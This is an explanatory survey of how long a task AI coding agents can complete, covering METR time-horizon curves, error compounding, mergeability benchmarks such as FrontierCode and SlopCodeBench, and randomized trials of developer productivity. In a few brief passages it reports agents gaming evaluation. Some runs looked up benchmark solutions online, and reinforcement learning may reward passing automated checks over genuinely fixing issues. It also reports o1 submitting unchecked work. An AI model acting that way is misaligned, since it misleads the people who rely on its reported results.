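
On METR's curve, GPT-5 does somewhat worse than Ord's formula predicts on short tasks and far better on long ones.

Some of this mismatch may come from the penalty that made METR's curves too flat until March 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted GPT-5's original results and found a slope of 1.110, steeper than the 0.815 implied by the two published horizons. With that slope and the same 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, close to Ord's prediction, but success at eight hours would be 20%, still twice what he predicts. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of an hour and ten minutes in METR's corrected figures, while a constant rate predicts almost four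 hours.

### Do agents recover, or are some tasks just easier?

One possible explanation is that the failure rate falls during a task, because an agent that survives the early stages has understood the problem, or because it notices and repairs its mistakes. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which adds a number κ to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

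If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the strongest between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent would complete 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate. These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

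But the same curve can arise without recovery. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 24 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon is about two hours. On eight-hour tasks it succeeds 40% of the time, because it completes most of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict 6%. Its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, whereas a single rate would predict 39 minutes. A mix of easy and hard tasks therefore produces both parts of GPT-5's mismatch, even though the failure rate stays constant within each task.

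Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has now proved a general version. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mix of constant failure rates can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mix of rates that rise during each task. GPT-5's published ratio of the two horizons is 0.18, so Hamilton's values below 1 are not evidence that agents recover.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, suggests treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. The agent's chance of success is then h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This formula gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 34 minutes and a 22% success rate at eight hours. It is closer to METR's curve than Ord's formula is, with no more adjustable numbers. The formula has no term for steps, but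 a mix of constant failure rates can produce exactly the same formula, so its better fit doesn't rule out errors that build up step by step.

There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs at one task agree much more often than METR's curves predict. METR's curve already averages over these differences. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they described only a task of typical difficulty. Its author, Moss, later conceded that this description of METR's method was wrong.

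Zhao also used the repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, passing it twice should be as hard as passing a task twice as long once. For the median strong model, it was only as hard as passing a task 1.4 times as long. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton found. The result held for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. That inference also depends on the first hour of an eight-hour task being no harder than a one-hour task.

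### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Whatever the exact curve, a small improvement at each step can make much longer tasks possible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked this out for an agent that gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake. It can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s:

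| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that number by ten. On a benchmark of short questions, the second improvement would look as if progress had stopped. If task length is measured by how long a human would take, a constant failure rate with a half-life of 137 minutes means a 0.5% chance of failure per minute of work. Cutting that to 0.14% would give a half-life of eight hours.

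Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number attached. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the accuracy of even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

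The models also got worse at single steps as they went on, partly because their own earlier mistakes were in the conversation. The more wrong answers Sinha and colleagues planted there, the lower the accuracy at the hundredth turn. Larger models were much more accurate after a long history free of errors, but not after one full of errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

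In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in one response while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. On that assumption, an advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points per step let GPT-5 go 18 times as far as Gemini.

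In programming, unlike in this experiment, an agent has to choose its own steps, which vary in difficulty. It can also often run a test and fix a mistake, whereas the experiment gave no credit for fixes. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Are long tasks harder than the sum of their parts?

Zhao tested directly whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. Every 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. Across 800 attempts at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right 87% of the time when the chain ended there and 72% of the time when it continued. A larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96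 steps than when it ended at 48.

The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the effect in Qwen and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, far fewer than an agent reads in files while programming. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct 24th value and set the remaining steps as a separate task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

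This is a serious problem for reading METR's curve as a failure rate per minute, because that reading assumes the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task. The same may not happen in programming, since these were arithmetic exercises done without tools.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., July 2026) proposed a way to measure what long tasks add beyond the difficulty of their parts. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four repairs when it starts each one from correct code. Ordinary compounding predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it actually succeeds 10% of the time, compounding doesn't explain the whole drop. The paper's measure, the *horizon residual*, is the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual one. Here it is 1.41, meaning that the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

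The residual doesn't show the cause. An agent may have damaged the code with its earlier edits or lost track of the goal in a long conversation. Peng and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing the conversation while keeping the code.

The ChainSWE benchmark gives an approximate measure of how much agents' earlier changes hurt their later work. It contains 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. Damage from earlier changes may therefore explain about half of these failures, and the agents would probably have failed the rest anyway.

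In SWE-Milestone, another benchmark they cite, agents scored around 80% or higher when tackling each stage of a project separately, but at best 38% when working through the stages continuously. Peng and colleagues point out that some of that gap may be ordinary compounding. ChainSWE is better evidence of a difficulty beyond compounding because it compares success on individual bugs.

### Longer tasks in other occupations

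Outside software, success may depend much less on length. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to over 12,000 examples of workplace tasks. They took the tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, keeping those where a language model could plausibly save time. People with experience of the work judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits.

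A tenfold increase in task length lowered this rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data, the decline was four times as steep in log-odds, so a tenfold increase would take a 60% success rate down to about 34%. In their own study, the decline for computing and mathematical occupations was nearly as shallow as the overall decline.

They checked several explanations for the difference. Leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed METR's slope, and errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, typically a factor of 5.5. They think the difference more likely comes from the tasks themselves, because METR's have more definite right answers.

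The format may matter just as much, because each prompt contained all the information needed and answers were limited to 700 words. A programmer's 20-hour job may involve hundreds of changes that all have to work together, which a page of text can't reproduce. Mertens and colleagues note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit probably cut few of them short. The study does show that a task can take a person much longer without becoming much harder for AI, but it shows little about how agents would perform on a week of connected work.

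A shallow curve also makes doubling times misleading. In this study, the length of tasks that models completed at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. Yet the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose only from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes.

### What raised success?

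Many people attribute the rise to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can score the attempts. The timing fits this explanation only loosely. METR's measured horizons began to climb quickly in 2024, and the gains continued with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, progress on an index combining many benchmarks had already sped up in early 2024, months before o1-preview.

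If this kind of training were the main cause, models might do best on the tasks most like it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on about 25 features, such as how close they were to likely training tasks and how easily an agent could check its work. Almost none of these features explained why four strong models did better or worse on a task than its length predicted. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because METR's tasks are all scored automatically and so differ little in how closely they resemble this training.

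The benefit of reasoning before acting is much clearer. In the adding test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100. Part of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach such models to reason. Sinha and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to write out their working also helped, though less.

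Agents have also become less likely to get stuck. GPT-4 often failed by repeating an action that didn't work, but o1 did so in only 2 of the 32 failures that Kwa and colleagues reviewed. However, o1 gave up early or submitted unchecked work in half of its failures. Using tools well also removes some opportunities for error, since one command can change hundreds of files that a model would otherwise have to edit one by one.

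Larger budgets help if the agent would otherwise run out. GPT-5, for example, scored much higher on SWE-bench Pro without a cost limit. Reading more text at once also helps, but only if the model can use it well. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, while smaller ones had become less accurate.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does. The choice of scaffold once changed GPT-4's score on SWE-bench issues tenfold, but it changed GPT-5.5's score by only about six points on SWE-bench Verified, where there was less room for improvement. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much of agents' ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The causes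 also overlap, because a model trained to reason and use tools can make better use of a large budget.

### Can the faster pace last?

*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. Reinforcement learning had begun as a small part of the computing budget, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post also mentions Ord's view that growth came mainly from letting models use more computing power on each task, which would also mean an early slowdown.

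Longer tasks also make training harder, according to Chen and colleagues. A model learns less from a pass or fail at the end of a longer task, because the result doesn't show which of many steps went wrong. Researchers are trying to replace that single result with feedback on individual steps. However, *METR Time Horizons* allows that better tools, models that keep learning after release, or AI help with AI research could keep growth fast or even speed it up.

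In the comments, one reader argued that the slowdown had already begun, because 80% horizons had returned to their earlier trend after o3. METR's figures supported this at first. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the 80% horizon had a doubling time of about nine months. But in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a much longer 80% horizon, which brought the doubling time since o3 down to about four months. METR's November 2026 update used a new set of longer tasks, and Faisal's report on it gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so there was no sign yet of the predicted return to seven months.

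Even if it does happen, the gains so far will remain. Doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven makes the time horizon about ten times longer after two years.

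## Whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use

METR's time horizons and most benchmark scores count a programming task as done when the agent's code passes a set of tests. Tests check what a program does on the inputs their author thought of. They rarely check the other things a maintainer considers before merging code, such as whether other programmers can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions and is properly documented, and how hard it will be to change later.

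One of the stdlib issues that METR gave to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 asked for a function that runs a given operation on every element of a list. Unlike the human programmer's version, Claude's also skipped empty positions and returned the list. The programmer's six tests didn't cover either difference, and the instructions didn't make clear which behaviour was right.

Other problems make no difference to the user at first. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the jsonschema project in which every warning in the program had to go through one new function, LOG_WARNING. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each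 long warning will be saved.

### METR's first comparison

METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests from the 2025 experiment, one per issue. They judged that none was fit to merge as it stood, although four had passed the human programmer's tests. All 15 had at least three of these five problems:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
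| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or style-check errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. But only four pull requests passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing pull requests mergeable. The original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours per issue across all 18 issues, so roughly a third of the work remained. This share is very uncertain because people outside the projects guessed the 26 minutes, and the four issues may have been shorter than average.

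Both projects are large and have strict standards, and many others would accept rougher code. METR also used a basic scaffold and thought better instructions, including good examples from the project, might close some of the gap.

### What the maintainers decided

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The main results use only the 265 solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted solutions that failed the tests as rejected. That seems fair, because when the maintainers reviewed 31 failing solutions to 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid solution had failed the tests.

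The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the code had passed tests. It also told them not to mark a change down for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

As a control, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% this time. Because reviewers disagree and a project's standards may change, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

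About 56% of the five models' solutions passed the tests. Adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the acceptance rate averaged about 32%, which is 24 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would therefore have refused a little under half of the passing solutions. Without that adjustment, the gap is 35 points, and they accepted only a little over a third of them.

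The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults that the tests missed, so style explains only part of the gap.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, though many solutions that would have failed the tests with earlier models now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

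METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of task length:

| Model | Passing solutions reviewed | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

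A model that succeeds half the time on 50-minute tasks when judged by tests reaches that rate only on eight-minute tasks when judged by maintainers. These estimates are less reliable than METR's usual time horizons because nearly all the tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, and the maintainer-based estimate depends on extrapolating below that range. METR is confident that the gap is large, but not of its exact size.

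METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Feedback made a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6 on LongCLI-Bench. METR also expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. It claims only that a score of 60% on this benchmark doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues without further help.

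The results of the 2025 review, in which nothing was mergeable, look much harsher than these, but its tasks also called for larger changes. The human fixes in that review changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample, and a larger change gives a reviewer more to object to.

### Grading for mergeability

Having maintainers read every solution is too slow for a benchmark that companies want to run on each new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. For the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from 36 projects, each spending over 40 hours per task.

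Every task has a list of criteria. Some are *blockers*, faults for which the maintainer would refuse the change, and a solution that fails even one scores zero. A solution that clears them all gets a weighted score that also covers lesser matters such as readability. The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check that the code works. If a good solution uses different names from the ones the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.
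- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes there can't have detected the problem.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines changed catch agents that alter unrelated code.
- A language model reads the change and grades its style and design.

The task writers tested the grading criteria by trying to get deliberately bad code to pass and by trying to write good solutions that would be wrongly rejected. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition made that comparison itself, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks because the company keeps them secret. Some of the criteria are debatable. The mixed use of LOG_WARNING was a blocker in its task, but a more relaxed maintainer might have merged the code and tidied it up later.

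In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led on FrontierCode with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A revised version of the benchmark, 1.1, gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 53.3% on version 1.1's main set of 100 tasks.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Code quality may not explain the whole difference, because harder tasks can also lower a score. Astra scored only 57.9% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition describes as fully specifying what the agent must do.

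Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks, including security fixes, from 55% more projects. The human-made solutions change 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful programmer would work out from the code. For instance, if the prompt describes a bug that also exists in a related place, the agent should fix it in both.

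| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The share of mergeable solutions from Claude Opus 5.5 must be at least as high as its score of 45.5%, and is probably somewhat higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria.

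The weaker models' scores fell far more than the two leaders' when the tasks became larger and had more unstated requirements. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight models the company compared. A model can apparently come close to the best on one set of mergeability criteria and still fall well behind on a harder one.

### What happens when agents build on their own code?

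A reviewer looks at one change at a time, but some bad decisions cause problems only several changes later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems that grow in stages, 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later stages, the tool must also support other languages, search by code structure and make automatic corrections. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it.

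At each stage, the agent gets new instructions and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They first give each function a mass:

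mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through a function, and a function with more than ten is overcomplicated. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, which grows to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%.

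None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Those tests include all the ones from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the new tests at each stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages, and it got the core features right at 66.8%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

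For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-run Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step. This difference in speed is less convincing than the difference in levels, because each stage of the agents' work adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while many of the human projects are so large that a single change hardly moves their averages.

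When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Part of that drop may be due to the comparison, which uses each model's best run under the plain prompt. The code started out better but usually still got worse from stage to stage. GPT-5.4 was the only exception among the three models tested this way.

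In the study, the agents' success on core features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. This doesn't establish that messy code caused the later failures, because the later features may be harder. The ChainSWE results are better evidence that agents' earlier changes hurt their later work.

### A fixed discount or slower progress?

If the ratio between the length of tasks on which agents can pass tests and the length on which they can write mergeable code stays constant, rapid growth will soon make up for the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times longer by tests than by maintainers' decisions, a difference of 2.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, maintainers would accept work of a given length nine or ten months after agents first passed tests on it. For GPT-5, whose horizon was about twenty times longer by tests, the delay would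 be about 15 months.

The gap matters much more if mergeability improves more slowly than test performance. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months apart, the time horizon measured by tests doubled about every four months, while the horizon measured by maintainers' judgments doubled about every seven and a half. If both trends continued for two more years, the gap would grow from sixfold to nearly fortyfold.

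METR's data don't show which of these possibilities is right. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR's 95% interval for the change in the time horizon's doubling time under maintainer review runs from two months shorter to 158 months longer.

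METR suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning may improve test scores faster than readability or design, because it rewards agents for passing automatic checks. The SlopCodeBench results partly support this. Average erosion rose from 0.70 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.75 for 4.6 and 0.76 for 4.7, meaning the newer models wrote slightly worse-structured code. Over a similar series of OpenAI models, it fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 had stood out as weak on code quality in METR's review.

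Code quality therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get stronger, but it can improve quickly. The best FrontierCode score rose from 34% to 53% between June and September 2026, which is also evidence against a lasting barrier to better code, although the benchmark changed slightly between those dates. METR considered it an open question how well language models can judge code in place of tests during training. If they can do this well, developers could train models to write good code much as they now train them to pass tests.

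Some of these standards might also matter less once agents do most of the maintenance, since agents read quickly and can handle repetitive code. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because tests, documentation and clear structure become more useful as a project grows. In SlopCodeBench, agents maintained only their own code, yet the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last.

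## Trials of programmers working with and without AI

Most programmers use AI as an assistant, so they want to know how much time it saves them. Benchmark scores don't measure this, because they leave out the time programmers spend explaining the task, waiting, and reading and repairing the result, as well as how quickly they might have written the code on their own. Comparing programmers who choose to use AI with those who don't is also misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways and people tend to use AI where they expect it to help.

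A randomized trial avoids these problems. Programmers list tasks they already planned to do, and a coin flip decides whether they may use AI on each one. Apart from whether AI is allowed, the two sets of tasks differ only by chance, so a difference in completion time too large to be chance must come from the AI.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of programmers working with and without AI, which METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

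Each developer listed real issues, splitting up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

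One issue came from the JavaScript library stdlib, where a function for splitting text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to be fixed without AI, and the work took 24 minutes.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

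log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for the fact that the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Those issues took 34% longer on average before this correction and 19% longer after it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% for the corrected estimate.

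A job that takes an hour without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with it. The interval only just excludes zero, and it widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues allowed for the small number of developers. The trial is stronger evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

Nobody expected this result, including the developers after they had finished:

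| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A developer who spent 71 minutes on a job with AI would typically have believed that it saved 18 minutes, when it had added 11. Their forecasts did predict which issues would take longest, but the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

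People's estimates of how much AI helps them have risen since the trial. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Most of them had not been in the trial, and the survey asked about value rather than time. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the estimates of the developers in the trial had been.

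### Why AI slowed the developers down

A time horizon doesn't include the time a person spends using the agent, so a slowdown is compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour. When METR gave real issues to an agent running this model, 38% of its solutions passed the tests, and those still needed roughly a third of the original work. Handing over every issue would save about a quarter of the total time (0.38 × 2/3). If prompting, waiting and checking took more than that, the developer would lose time. The developers in the trial worked more interactively than this, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

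Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the rest. They warn that the trial was too small to confirm or rule out any single reason.

The developers' expertise probably contributed to the slowdown, which was greater on issues where they considered themselves experts and needed little reference material. One developer, who was using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control program Git, thought AI had saved him three hours. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers can work many times faster than outsiders on their own projects, so AI had to improve on work that was already very fast.

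High standards are harder to test as a cause, because all the projects had them. Every developer said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that the program could still handle old data. After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 15 more minutes working on the code with AI and nine without. That difference could be chance, so most of the extra time must have come earlier.

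Screen recordings show where some of the extra time went. With AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about nine minutes of a 71-minute job, not counting the time spent writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent much of their review time on code they didn't keep. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this saved less time than working with the AI added.

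The models were among the best available at the time, so a poor choice of tools doesn't explain the result. Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain it either, at least over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer initially known to have more experience than that appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they had also used Cursor for over 100 hours, and the combined speedup for the two was roughly zero.

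Problems with the experiment are also unlikely to explain the slowdown. It was nearly the same whether issues were timed from screen recordings or from the developers' own reports, and Becker and colleagues saw only three uses of forbidden AI in 54 recordings. Better models might still have changed the result, and METR tested that next.

### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

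| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

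METR's trial was difficult to run because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

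Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It also thinks this problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

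If developers have become slower at working without AI, that could partly offset the bias by making AI look more helpful. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR raised the possibility of fading skills in its first trial but has not measured the effect.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the same data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. This gives some support to METR's view that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains, but no analysis of the completed tasks can show how large those gains would have been.

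Time itself had also become hard to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

### Estimating time saved from agents' transcripts

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR had GPT-5 estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. It then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

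The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but they were mostly higher, and METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison.

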